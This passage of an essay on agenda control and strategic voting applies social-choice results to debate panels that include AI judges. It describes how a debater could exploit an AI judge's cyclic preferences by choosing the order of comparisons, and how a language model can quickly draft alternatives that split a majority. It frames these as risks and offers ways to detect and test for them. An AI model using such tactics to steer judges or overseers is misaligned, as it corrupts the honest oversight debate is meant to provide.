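Robin Farquharson pioneered the analysis of voting by people who foresee later votes in a 1969 book, but according to *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) he did not go beyond three alternatives. Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi (1978) solved longer agendas by working backwards. No votes follow the last one, so judges vote sincerely in it. Each possible last vote can then be replaced by its winner, which makes the vote before it the last one, and the same step is repeated back to the first vote.

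The flood panel could consider its four answers in 12 orders. With this method, the verdict is Y in six of them, X in three, Z in three and W in none. The answer that enters last never wins, whereas with sincere judges it won in nine of the 12 orders. In general, foresighted judges choose the last answer only if it is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, at least one earlier answer beats it. Once the latest of these to enter has survived its own first vote, the panel will keep it, because any answer that enters between it and the last answer would lose to the last answer in the final vote. A majority can therefore always get something it prefers to the last answer.

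Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, describe sincere and foresighted voting as mirror images, the first based on "memory" and the second on "foresight". A debater who would ask for last place on the agenda when judges are sincere should therefore avoid it when they are foresighted.

### What a fixed agenda cannot reach

Sincere judges moved from Z to the slow levee (W) when the agenda was to propose Y, then X, then W. Under the same agenda, foresighted judges accept Y but then refuse X, because they know that X would lose to W in the last vote and a majority prefers Y to W, so the verdict is Y.

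No other fixed agenda under the amendment procedure would get W adopted from this default. One answer covers another if it beats that answer and also beats everything that answer beats. Z covers W, because Z beats both W and X, and X is the only answer that W beats. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that when foresighted judges know the whole agenda, the agenda cannot produce an answer that the default covers. They circulated an earlier version in 1981 as *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, and its main conclusion was that rules for constructing an agenda limit what majorities can choose.

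Ali and colleagues state this limit in a form that is easier to check. With a fixed agenda, the setter can get an answer adopted if it beats the default, or if it beats something that beats the default. Y beats Z, and X beats Y, so she can get either Y or X. To get X, she proposes it first and Y second, so that rejecting X would lead to Y. For W to pass in the same way, rejecting it would have to lead to X. But Z beats both X and W, so a majority would rather keep Z than end up with either. The setter ranks the answers W, X, Y, Z, so she has to settle for X, her second choice.

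If the chair can order the whole list, with no default that must come first, the possible verdicts of foresighted judges form the Banks set (Banks 1985, *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*). This set always lies within the uncovered set, and on the flood panel it contains X, Y and Z.

The protection depends on the amendment procedure. Suppose the chair uses the successive procedure and announces that the panel will accept or reject W, then X, then Y, with Z as the default if it rejects all three. A panel that reached Y would accept it over Z, so rejecting X leads to Y. A majority prefers X to Y, so rejecting W leads to X. A majority also prefers W to X. Judges 1 and 3 accept W in the first vote, even though both foresee the later votes and prefer Z to W. Miller proved in 1977 that any member of the top cycle can win this way.

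In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz criticised the reassuring results for assuming amendment agendas, because actual agendas, notably in Congress, often take other forms. Once they allowed every form common in parliamentary practice, the agenda had more influence on the result, even when voters foresaw later votes. A designer who relies on announcing the agenda should therefore also specify the amendment procedure.

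### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to announce all her proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let her choose each one after seeing the previous result. She can't bind herself to later proposals, so the judges expect her to propose whatever suits her at the time. On the flood panel, this lack of commitment lets her get W.

Suppose there are three rounds. In each, the setter makes one proposal and the panel chooses between it and the current answer. In the last round, she will propose her favourite among the answers that beat the current one. If the current answer is Z, she proposes Y, the only answer that beats it. If it is Y, she proposes X. If it is X, both Z and W beat it, and she proposes W, which she prefers. The table gives the verdict that foresighted judges should expect from each current answer.

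| Current answer | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

To fill in the second column, suppose Z is current with two rounds left and the setter proposes Y. If the panel rejects Y, Z stays current with one round left, and the final result is Y. If the panel accepts Y, the final result is X. A majority prefers X to Y, so the panel accepts. With three rounds left, rejecting Y leads to X and accepting it leads to W. Judges 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so the panel again accepts Y, and the final result is W.

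The same two judges pass all three proposals. In the first vote, Judge 1 votes for their last choice, Y, over their first, Z. In the second, Judge 3 also votes for their last choice, X, over their first, Y. Both judges have reasoned correctly, but both end up with an answer they like less than the default.

The setter could even propose W immediately. All three judges prefer Z to W, but Judges 1 and 3 would still choose W in a direct vote between the two, because rejecting W would lead to X, which they like even less. Judges 1 and 3 would do better if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep Z. But Judge 1 couldn't count on Judge 3 to keep the agreement, because in the last round the setter would propose Y, which Judge 3 prefers to Z. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken the setter.

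Their theorem depends on a condition they call manipulability, which requires that for every answer except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. If this holds and the number of rounds is at least the number of answers minus one, she gets her favourite from any default. If it doesn't hold, some defaults prevent her from getting it. For example, if Judge 3 preferred X to W, only Z would beat X, and the setter likes Z less than X. She could then get X adopted but not W, however many rounds she had.

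The condition depends on the setter's ranking as well as the judges'. A setter could rank the four flood answers in 24 ways, and 10 of those rankings satisfy the condition. So with a short list, an adaptive setter is powerful but not certain to get her way.

A debater who picks the next comparison during a debate is in this setter's position and doesn't need to know whether the judges look ahead. Proposing Y, then X, then W leads both sincere and foresighted judges to choose W. With a fixed agenda, the debater would have to guess correctly whether the judges look ahead. Announcing Y, X, W in advance produces W if the judges are sincere but Y if they are foresighted. Announcing X, then Y produces Y if they are sincere and X if they are foresighted. Ali and colleagues expect that judges with partial foresight might be just as vulnerable to an adaptive setter, but they have not proved it, and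 they suspect the answer depends on how far ahead each judge looks.

Switching between the amendment and successive procedures does not change an adaptive setter's result, as long as each available answer can be proposed on the same terms. Putting the original default last does limit her, as it did McKelvey's setter, and here she would have to settle for Y. The panel must then close the question, because if the setter can reopen it with the new verdict as the default, each decision becomes one round of a longer game and Ali and colleagues' theorem applies again.

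### More issues, side payments and deadlines

Ali and colleagues prove that manipulability almost always holds when answers can vary freely on at least three dimensions and judges prefer answers closer to their ideal points. With exactly three dimensions, it holds if no four of the ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane. Even if the judges agree closely with one another and the setter wants something far from all of them, she can get her ideal point, or something arbitrarily close to it, given enough rounds.

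Two dimensions are not enough if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the judges' ideal points. On the budget panel, this is true of a setter who wants to cut levee spending by 2 million and leave the upstream budget alone. She can get around this by adding a third issue, such as the completion date, even if she is already satisfied with the default date. In a debate, adding an issue may take only one more clause in the draft.

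The yolk still limits how far each round can move the panel outward, because an adaptive setter can only reach results that the same number of successive majority votes could have reached. Capping the number of amendments therefore helps against her, though with only a few answers the cap may have to be very low.

Her task is easier if proposals can also redistribute money. Suppose a $3 million compensation fund gives $1 million to each judge's neighbourhood. With one round left, the setter can take one neighbourhood's share, because the other two judges will agree if each gains a dollar. With two rounds, she can take a second share, and with three she can take all but a few dollars. The bundles discussed earlier won votes by giving each judge something worthwhile, but here the judges accept almost nothing because refusing would leave a majority of them slightly worse off.

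Ali and colleagues prove that any question becomes manipulable when proposals can include such transfers, provided that no judge has a veto. If *q* of *n* judges must approve a proposal, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. On a panel of nine, this limit rises from three rounds when the rule requires five or six votes to five rounds when it requires seven and nine when it requires eight.

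A deadline also gives the setter power. Without a last round, voting continues until the setter leaves the current answer alone or the panel rejects a proposal. If X were the current answer, she would go on to propose W, so the judges know that accepting X means getting W. They prefer Y to W, so they refuse to move from Y to X. Starting from Z, the best the setter can get is Y. With a fixed number of rounds, the same setter gets Y if there is one round, X if there are two, and W if there are three or more.

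More generally, a setter does at least as well with more rounds if one of them is certain to be the last, but she never does better with no limit than with a single round. She therefore has an incentive to create a deadline, perhaps by declaring an emergency. A debate protocol with a fixed number of rounds already gives her one. But removing the deadline does not help if the judges are sincere, because they will follow her to W and she can stop there.

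These results also assume a single setter and rankings that everyone knows. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) study equilibrium agendas without assuming a particular protocol for proposals. Under the amendment procedure, the possible outcomes are again the Banks set, which excludes the slow levee. Letting both debaters propose comparisons may therefore provide some of the protection that foresight alone does not.

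Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, prove in a general model that the same conditions protect an institution from agenda manipulation and expose it to capture by special interests. For a debate panel, the comparable risk is that someone who can't control the agenda will try to influence the judges directly.

### A chair who doesn't know the judges' preferences

So far, the setter has known every judge's ranking. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a chair who knows none of them. Her panel ranks all the answers by voting on pairs, and she chooses each pair after seeing the earlier results. The winner of each vote is ranked above the loser. Because the ranking has to be transitive, the panel doesn't vote on a pair whose order already follows from earlier results.

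The chair can use insertion sort, a standard method for ordering a list. She starts with a vote between her two least favourite answers. Then she takes her next least favourite and puts it to a vote against each ranked answer, from the top down, until it wins or reaches the bottom. She repeats this until she has placed her favourite.

Suppose the chair of the flood panel ranks the answers W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. She first has the panel compare Y with Z, and Y wins. The panel then compares X with Y, and X wins, which also places it above Z. Last, it compares W with X, and W wins and goes to the top. After three votes, the panel has adopted the chair's ranking, though she knew nothing about the judges. That ranking puts W above Z, although all three judges prefer Z to W.

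She succeeds by avoiding two mistakes. After Y beat Z, she could have asked the panel to compare X with Z, but X would have lost. She compared X with Y instead, and X's win placed it above Z without a vote between the two. If Z had beaten Y, the mistake would have been to compare X with Y next, because a loss would have put X below both. In that case, she should compare X with Z first.

Curello and Sinander prove that a chair who always avoids both mistakes will never regret her choices, because even if she later learned how the panel would have voted on every pair, she could find no achievable ranking that was unambiguously closer to her own. Insertion sort has this property because whenever the chair and the majority both prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer ends up ranked higher. It either wins when the two meet or has already beaten an answer ranked above the other.

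But a chair may regret the result if she cares only about first place. Suppose she ranks the answers Z, Y, X, W, and insertion sort produces the ranking Y, Z, W, X. If she had known the judges' preferences, she could have put Z first by holding votes on Z and W, W and X, and X and Y. That would have put the other three answers in the reverse of her order, so neither ranking is unambiguously better for her. Insertion sort puts the chair's favourite first for 18 of the 24 rankings she could have, whereas a fully informed chair could do so for all 24.

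The answer that insertion sort puts first would also win under the amendment procedure if the answers entered in order from the chair's least favourite to her favourite. A chair who knows only that the judges vote sincerely can therefore do well by putting the answers she likes later in the order.

The theorem assumes that the result for each pair doesn't depend on earlier votes. Curello and Sinander justify this by showing that sincere voting is a judge's only dominant strategy, in a limited sense. Compared with sincere voting, no other strategy ever produces a ranking unambiguously closer to the judge's own, and every other strategy sometimes produces one unambiguously further away. A judge who cares especially about one pair might still gain from voting insincerely.

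The theory also applies to a single judge. Curello and Sinander describe a leader with inconsistent pairwise judgements and a crafty adviser who chooses which questions to ask, and suggest Henry VIII and Cardinal Wolsey as an example. An AI judge whose pairwise preferences form a stable cycle is in the same position as the leader. A debater who picks the next comparison could exploit the cycle without testing the judge beforehand. Exploiting it is much harder if the protocol compares every pair and reports any conflicts, because it then skips no votes to keep the ranking transitive.

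### Do people vote with foresight?

In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989), committees voted through a fixed sequence of two-way choices. Participants voted sincerely at first, then anticipated later votes more as they gained experience. Repeating the meeting with the same preferences encouraged this foresight more than publicly announcing how many voters had each set of preferences.

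A debate panel usually decides a question once, so it resembles a committee at its first meeting. Eckel and Holt's results suggest that information about the other judges is a poor substitute for practice. Practice questions may help, although a judge who has learned the pattern of votes in one question may not work out the pattern in another.

*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which public projects to fund. They vote under several agendas, which produce a cycle and too much spending, and then discuss how agenda design and strategic voting can change the result. The exercise doesn't measure how often people look ahead to later votes, but it is an easy-to-run model for training human judges.

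People can also look ahead in ways that the theory doesn't predict. The members of Fischbacher and Schudy's committees traded votes, for example, and an agenda setter who relied on exact backward reasoning would have misjudged them.

It is hard to tell from legislative records whether voters looked ahead. Curello and Sinander cite several studies to support their view that non-strategic voting is the norm in the US Congress. But Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated sincerity*, proves that when everyone's preferences are known and the agenda is itself chosen strategically, foresighted voting under the amendment procedure looks exactly like sincere voting. Proposers who expect foresight put forward only proposals that voters would also support sincerely. So even if an auditor found that every judge's votes matched sincere voting, some judges might still have looked ahead.

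None of these experiments used AI judges. An AI judge that sees one comparison per prompt, with no mention of later ones, can only vote sincerely. Feld and colleagues make this point about any voter who sees proposals one at a time. Adding the agenda to the prompt would help but would not be enough, because Judge 1 also had to know that X would beat Y and that Y would beat Z. If the designer already has the rankings needed to supply this information, the panel could choose from the complete majority relation without a sequence of votes.

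Foresight also makes individual votes harder to use as evidence of what judges prefer. Judge 1's vote for Y over Z in the three-round example would look like a preference for Y, even though Judge 1 ranks Y last. Debaters trained on such votes would learn from comparisons that do not reflect what the judges think of the answers.

Aki Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is likely to be beneficial when voters are unsure of one another's preferences, because the results then reflect how strongly voters feel. A judge who likes their second choice almost as much as their first will give up the first more readily than a judge who sees a large difference between them. Developers who use the votes as training data could ask AI judges to record their honest preferences separately from their votes.

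To find out whether an AI judge looks ahead, a designer needs a case in which a sincere judge and a foresighted one would vote differently. One such case is a judge with Judge 1's ranking voting on Z against X, then on the winner against Y. The designer can ask for the first vote under three conditions: with no information about what follows, with the agenda, and with both the agenda and the other judges' rankings. A sincere judge will choose Z every time. A judge who switches to X only when shown the other judges' rankings can look ahead but needs to know how the others will vote.

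## Riker's heresthetics and the dispute over how common cycles are

Most of the tactics described so far are what William Riker called heresthetic, from the Greek for choosing, which means winning by arranging the choice others face. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, contrasts it with rhetoric, in which a speaker tries to convert others by argument. A debater might use rhetoric to convince Judge 2 that levees last longer than expected. Using heresthetic, the debater could instead arrange for the floodplain plan to face the buyouts and be eliminated before the levee comes up, without changing any judge's opinion.

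Riker described three forms of heresthetic: controlling the agenda, voting strategically, and raising a new consideration that divides a winning majority. He thought people turn to them when they badly want to win and expect to lose. He also concluded that the possibility of such manoeuvres makes majority verdicts meaningless. His critics reply that cycles hardly ever occur.

### Splitting a winning majority

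Suppose the flood panel has only two answers, the floodplain plan (Y) and the immediate levee (Z). Y wins with the votes of Judges 2 and 3. A debater who wants Z can add the buyouts (X), which Judge 2 likes best and Judge 3 likes least. The debater then asks for a vote between X and Y, which X wins, and then a vote between X and Z, which Z wins. A majority still prefers Y to Z, but the panel has adopted Z.

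Gerry Mackie, whose book *Democracy Defended* is a long reply to Riker, describes the same trick with percentages in *Strategic voting and agenda control* (2003). In his example, 60 per cent of voters prefer A to B. The minority proposes C, which beats A with 70 per cent of the vote and then loses to B by the same margin. This happens if half of the majority ranks the answers C, A, B, the other half ranks them A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. B then wins, but Mackie points out that the trick works only if nobody can call another vote between A and B.

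A debater can also split a majority without adding an answer. In the levee-height example, three metres beat two, four and five because the judges compared the answers along a single line. Suppose the advocate of two metres argues that a three-metre levee is just high enough for the town to allow new houses behind it, but too low to protect them in a severe flood. Judge 3, who used to rank the heights from five metres down to two, moves three metres to last place. Two metres now beats three with Judges 1 and 3, three beats four with Judges 1 and 2, and four beats two with Judges 2 and 3. The advocate can win by having three and four meet first, because three eliminates four and then loses to two.

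This tactic can rely on the judges' existing values. According to Policy & Politics' *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners*, policymakers who can't persuade people to support an unpopular policy can still win by reframing it to draw on attitudes those people already hold. Judge 3 always cared about safety but hadn't connected it with new houses.

### A three-way vote in the Roman Senate

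Around AD 105, the Roman consul Afranius Dexter died violently, and the Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Nobody knew whether he had killed himself, they had murdered him, or he had ordered them to kill him. Pliny the Younger, a senator and lawyer, described the hearing in a letter to a legal expert, available in English on the website Attalus. The senators were sitting as judges, so this case is closer to a debate panel than most examples from legislatures.

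Pliny proposed acquittal, some senators proposed banishment to an island, and others proposed death. Senators voted by moving to one side of the house or the other. Those who favoured banishment and those who favoured death sat together to defeat acquittal first and settle their own disagreement later. Pliny demanded that they separate and that the Senate count all three groups.

He argued that death and banishment had no more in common than banishment and acquittal, so their supporters should not vote as one party. He asked his reader to imagine three judges, each favouring a different sentence, and to say why two of them should combine against the third. He also considered a comparison with the games, where a gladiator who draws a bye waits to fight the winner of an earlier round. He objected that the proposals would no longer have equal chances. One could make the same complaint about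 entering last under the amendment procedure.

Pliny had good reason to want a three-way count, because acquittal had the most supporters. In the Attalus translation, supporters of acquittal outnumber the other two groups combined, but then acquittal would have won under either procedure. In Betty Radice's translation, quoted by The Historian's Hut, they outnumber each of the other groups separately, which makes better sense of the story. Vasić (2023), in *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote*, assumes that about 40 per cent favoured acquittal, 30 per cent banishment and 30 per cent death. Acquittal would then win a three-way count but lose to a combined vote for punishment.

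Pliny got the procedure he wanted. The senator who had proposed death then withdrew the proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny thought the senator was afraid that acquittal would win otherwise. Pliny wrote that one of the two remaining proposals won, but he didn't say which. Vasić and The Historian's Hut both conclude that it was banishment, which is likely if the numbers were anything like Vasić's.

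There was probably no majority cycle in this case. The three outcomes lie on a line from mild to severe, with banishment in the middle. On Vasić's figures, banishment was the Condorcet winner: it beats acquittal by 60 to 40 with the help of those who wanted death, and it beats death by 70 to 30 with the help of those who wanted acquittal. Pliny tried to defeat it by changing how the Senate counted votes, and his opponents restored it by voting strategically. The two-stage vote he objected to would also have led to banishment.

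Vasić considers it wrong to invent a procedure during a meeting, though a three-way vote is legitimate if everyone agrees to it beforehand. This is good advice for a debate panel too. Pliny's arguments about the similarity of the sentences were reasonable, but he made them when he could already see who was sitting with whom.

### Choosing a president in 1787

Riker's 1984 study traces how the convention that wrote the United States Constitution settled on a way to choose the president. Each state's delegation had one vote. The opening plan, from Virginia, gave the choice to the national legislature. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania led the opposition because they thought this would make the president dependent on the legislature.

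| Date | Proposal | States for and against |
|---|---|---|
| June | Election by the national legislature | 8–2 |
| 17 July | Election by the citizens | 1–9 |
| 19 July | Electors appointed by the state legislatures | 6–3, one divided |
| 24 July | Return to election by the national legislature | 7–4 |
| 24 August | The two houses of the legislature to vote jointly | 7–4 |
| 24 August | Electors chosen by the people | 5–6 |
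| 24 August | Electors, with no method specified | 4–4, two divided |
| 6 September | The electoral college | 9–2 |

Popular election had little chance. Many delegates thought voters were unable to judge the candidates, and James Madison of Virginia observed that the southern states would lose influence because their enslaved populations couldn't vote. The opponents of legislative election therefore needed another approach.

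Many delegates feared intrigue whenever a legislature chose an executive. The plan limited this danger by restricting the president to one seven-year term. On 17 July, William Houstoun of Georgia got the convention to postpone the question of the term's length and then, by six votes to four, to remove the ban on a second term. James McClurg of Virginia next proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", which meant for life. Morris seconded the motion, which failed by four votes to six.

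Madison wrote that many who voted for the motion probably didn't want a president for life. They wanted to alarm the supporters of legislative election by suggesting that the only alternatives were intrigue at every election or something like a monarchy. Riker calculates that at least ten delegates must have voted for the motion. Madison counted only three or four who favoured life tenure, so at least six voted against their own preference. Two days later, the convention reconsidered the whole question and adopted electors, but it soon reversed that decision because delegates from distant states complained about the cost of sending electors to a central meeting.

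In Riker's account, the winning side made the decisive mistake. On 24 August, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported legislative election, proposed that the two houses vote jointly. This would have let the House of Representatives outvote the Senate, where the small states had just won equal representation. His motion passed, but it turned the question of how to choose the president into another dispute between large and small states. New Jersey and Delaware, which had voted in July to return the choice to the legislature, both voted for electors later that day.

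Riker finds a cycle in these votes. In July, legislative election without a joint ballot had beaten electors. In August, it lost to legislative election with a joint ballot, which then tied with electors. He argues that legislative election would probably have survived if Rutledge had kept quiet. Instead, the convention referred the deadlocked question to a committee in which Morris and his allies had a majority.

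The committee's plan gave nearly everyone something they wanted. Electors would meet in their own states, so those from distant states would avoid a long journey. Small states got more electors than their populations justified, and state legislatures could let the people choose the electors. The convention moved the tie-breaking vote from the Senate to the House, with one vote for each state, and approved the plan.

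Riker suspects that Morris arranged the whole sequence of motions on 17 July, but says that nobody can verify this, and he accepts that one anecdote can't establish a general rule. The individual manoeuvres are better documented. McClurg's supporters voted strategically, Rutledge raised a consideration that split his own majority, and the committee's members controlled the agenda by writing the final proposal.

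In *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Epstein and Shvetsova (2002) modelled when a Chief Justice would use similar tactics and compared the predictions with the private papers of two former justices. They concluded that Riker's ideas could support a general theory of politics. Two justices' papers are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and a Chief Justice could use these tactics even when there is no cycle, as Pliny did.

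### Why Riker thought verdicts lacked meaning

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker made a wider argument against what he called populism, the view that voting reveals what the people want and that governments ought to carry it out. He reasoned that the procedure determines the result when preferences form a cycle, that people can exploit the procedure or create a cycle by adding alternatives, and that someone who knows only the result can't tell whether either has happened.

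Riker concluded that manipulated results are meaningless, and that the others are too, "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". If the people "speak in meaningless tongues" (quoted in Ingham, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, 2013), they can't give anyone a command, so populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Riker also called such results arbitrary, by which he meant, according to *Can populism be defended*, that they can't reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences, not that they are random or unpredictable.

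The last step is the weakest when applied to a panel. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* objects that Riker treats a hypothetical possibility as real. A panel's chair can also collect every judge's ranking, while an observer of a legislature usually can't collect every legislator's. If the rankings are honest and show a Condorcet winner, that finding holds regardless of any attempt to manipulate the agenda. Riker's worry remains where judges may have misreported their rankings, or where somebody shaped the list of answers before the judges saw it.

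"Meaningless" is also too strong when there is a cycle. The flood panel's votes can't show which of X, Y and Z is best, but they rule out "spend nothing", which lost to every other answer. *Public Choice Defended*, a critical review of Mackie's book, similarly explains that in politics the incoherence generally concerns outcomes that could win majority support, whereas dictators would almost certainly impose rules that no majority would accept.

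### Mackie's reply

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie describes Riker's position as a claim that democratic politics is in "pervasive political disequilibrium". In the chapter *New dimensions*, Mackie traces how Riker retreated from part of this claim. In 1958, Riker thought cycles were common but rarely detected. By 1982, he accepted that cycles nobody contrived are "quite rare", and that even mild agreement about what the issue is guarantees a Condorcet winner. From then on, his case depended on people who create cycles deliberately or manipulate the vote in other ways.

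Mackie answers that Riker would have to show such manipulation is frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy. Riker instead offered a series of historical cases, and Mackie re-examines each one.

One of Riker's examples concerned the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 amendment to ban slavery in any territory the United States acquired from Mexico. Its supporters attached it to an appropriation bill, and Riker saw a cycle in the resulting votes. Mackie's *Democracy Defended* argues that Riker misread the congressional record and that a correct reading shows no cycle. Mackie attributes the appropriation's initial failure to "mischiefs and blunders".

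In *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, Mackie argues that Riker's cycle of 1787 comes from treating similar proposals as identical. In July, the state legislatures were to appoint the electors, while the tied motion of 24 August didn't specify who would choose them. McClurg had also gone home, and Virginia had switched sides and back again. A cycle has to come from one group's preferences over one set of answers, and votes taken a month apart on different wordings are poor evidence of those preferences. Even on Riker's reading, one of the three results was a tie.

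Mackie's argument seems stronger than Riker's, but both agree that supporters of electors dominated the committee. Mackie takes this as a sign that there was no cycle, since the convention chose the committee's members itself. It also means that one side got to write the final proposal. So even if Mackie is right that there was no cycle, agenda control may still have made a difference.

He also claims that almost every developed and published example of a political cycle has been refuted, and that cycles are of no practical importance. Grofman, who worked with Feld on the limits of agenda control, takes a position between the two. Despite McKelvey's theorem, he expects most voting outcomes to be fairly central and stable when there are two or three dimensions.

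### How often chance produces a cycle

If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle among three answers is one in eighteen, or 5.6 per cent, for three judges and 6.9 per cent for five. It approaches 8.8 per cent for very large panels.

The last figure comes from a short argument. Take one answer, A, and score each judge +1 for preferring A to B and −1 for the reverse. Do the same for A and C. A judge ranks A above both rivals a third of the time, below both a third of the time, and between them a third of the time, so the product of the two scores averages 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This is the correlation between the two comparisons. When there are many judges, the total scores follow a normal distribution with that correlation, and the probability that both totals are positive is

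1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / (2π) ≈ 0.304.

That is A's chance of being the Condorcet winner. B and C have the same chance, and at most one of the three can be the Condorcet winner, so there is one 91.2 per cent of the time and a cycle the other 8.8 per cent.

Adding answers makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

| Answers | No Condorcet winner, three judges | No Condorcet winner, very large panel |
|---|---|---|
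| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |

Real judges don't rank answers at random. Suppose one of three answers is a natural compromise, like banishment in Pliny's case, and let *q* be the probability that a judge ranks it last. If the judge is otherwise equally likely to hold any ranking, the probability that three judges form a cycle is

(3/8) × *q* × (1 − *q*)².

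With random rankings, *q* is one third and the formula gives 5.6 per cent again. The risk of a cycle falls to 3.0 per cent if only one judge in ten would rank the compromise last, and to 0.4 per cent if only one in a hundred would. If no judge would rank it last, the rankings are single-peaked and a cycle is impossible.

Larger panels make cycles less likely here, the opposite of their effect with random rankings. When one judge in ten ranks the compromise last, 67.5 per cent of judges prefer it to any given rival. In a very large panel it therefore almost certainly wins both comparisons, and cycles almost never occur. A panel of three drawn from the same population still has a cycle 3 per cent of the time, because two unusual judges are enough for a majority.

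Shared structure can also make cycles more common. If a population is split equally among people who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, a panel of three has a 22 per cent chance of including one of each, which produces a cycle. In a very large panel, a cycle is practically certain. Assuming random rankings therefore overstates how common cycles are only if the population doesn't already lean towards one.

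### Cycles in recorded votes

Adrian van Deemen's *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014) brings together 37 studies of 265 elections, large and small. Twenty-five of the elections, or 9.4 per cent, had a majority cycle. The rate for votes in general is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle.

Ranked ballots provide less selective evidence. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune (2023) studied more than 180 American ranked-ballot elections held between 2004 and 2022 and found that nearly all had a Condorcet winner. The best-known exception is the 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat. The preference data that Bredereck and colleagues used also suggest that Condorcet winners are common.

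These data support Mackie on large elections. They are weaker evidence about a panel of three or five, both for the reason just given and because candidates in an election often differ mainly along a familiar political spectrum, and answers to a new policy question may not. No comparable survey covers panels of AI judges. A panel of copies of one model should rarely produce cycles if each copy ranks the answers consistently, because the copies will mostly agree. But if the model's own preferences form a loop, adding copies will reproduce it.

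A low rate of cycles would not show that procedure has little effect. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) treats majority cycles and the sensitivity of results to the voting method as separate problems. In Pliny's Senate, the result depended on the voting method even though there was no majority cycle.

### Creating a cycle on purpose

Surveys count the cycles among answers that reached a vote, so they don't measure how many cycles a losing debater could have created by adding another answer. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues on broader grounds that Riker's critics miss the point even if they are right that cycles are rare. We can quantify the risk for a debate panel.

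Suppose two of three judges prefer A to B, and B's advocate wants to add an answer, C, that beats A and loses to B. C will do this only if the third judge ranks it between B and A, while one of the other two ranks it first and the other last. If C is equally likely to take any of the three places in each judge's ranking, the chance is 2 in 27, or about 7 per cent. An advocate who can draft nine such answers and test them privately has an even chance of finding one that works. With thirty, the chance is about 90 per cent.

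Even a large majority can be vulnerable to this trick. On a panel with an odd number of judges, one dissenter is enough in principle to create a cycle. If four of five judges prefer A to B, the trick works when two of them rank C first, the other two rank C last, and the dissenter ranks the answers B, C, A. C then beats A by three votes to two, and B beats C by the same margin. The larger the majority, the more precisely C has to divide it, so the trick is much harder to arrange than against a majority of two.

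If all the judges prefer A to B, adding one new answer, C, can't lead the panel from A to B. That would take a majority that prefers C to A and a majority that prefers B to C. The two majorities must share at least one judge, and that judge would have to prefer B to A. Adding two new answers can work, as when the floodplain and the buyouts led the flood panel from the immediate levee to the slow one.

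Real proposals don't fall at random in the judges' rankings. Many drafts will be too similar to an existing answer or too implausible to divide the judges, which lowers the advocate's chances. But the advocate can improve them by choosing an answer that some of the majority are known to love and others to hate. A language model can also write thirty drafts in minutes, while the historical evidence that cycles are rare comes from settings where drafting and testing a proposal took much more effort.

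### Recognising an attempt to split the majority

A panel's chair can look for several signs that someone has raised a new answer or consideration in order to split a majority:

- The debater brings it up only after learning that their own answer is losing.
- The debater supports the new answer against the leader but argues against it as soon as it meets their own. The chair can ask whether they would accept it as the verdict.
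- The debater applies a new consideration to the leading answer but not to their own.
- The debater also asks for a particular order of votes, especially one in which the two original answers never meet.

The timing is weak evidence, because an honest debater who is losing also has good reason to look for something the judges have overlooked. An honest debater might also oppose the new answer later, because they consider it second best. The request about the order of votes is stronger evidence, because someone who only wants the judges to think about displaced families has no need to prevent a vote between the levee and the floodplain.

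None of these signs justifies excluding a consideration that is true and relevant. If a three-metre levee really would encourage people to build in a dangerous place, Judge 3 was wrong to overlook it, and a chair who kept it out would be protecting a majority that depended on judges not considering it. Debate is partly meant to raise such considerations. The distinction between rhetoric and heresthetic is also not always clear. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had wanted a president dependent on the legislature but ended up defending the electoral college as a way to make the president independent, which Riker calls "a remarkable instance of persuasion."

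New alternatives can also be improvements. The electoral college came from manoeuvring by people who kept losing, but nine of the eleven states supported it because it met objections the earlier plans hadn't. Riker found it astonishing that a compromise assembled over a weekend had served adequately for two centuries.

The chair can therefore admit the new material, let the other debaters challenge it, and ask how it bears on every answer. The panel should then vote again on the original pair. After the debater added the buyouts to the flood list, the floodplain plan would still have beaten the levee by two votes to one, so the addition changed how the panel reached its verdict but didn't change any judge's opinion of those two answers. After the argument about new houses, two metres would have beaten three because Judge 3 had changed their mind. That argument should count, but the panel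 now has a cycle among two, three and four metres and can't let the order of votes decide between them.

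## Choosing a voting rule and auditing the verdict

If every judge ranks all the answers, or the panel votes on every pair, the chair cannot influence the verdict through the order of votes, because all the comparisons are counted together. Someone must still choose the rule for counting them, and in a majority cycle that choice can decide the verdict.

### Seven rules and one set of ballots

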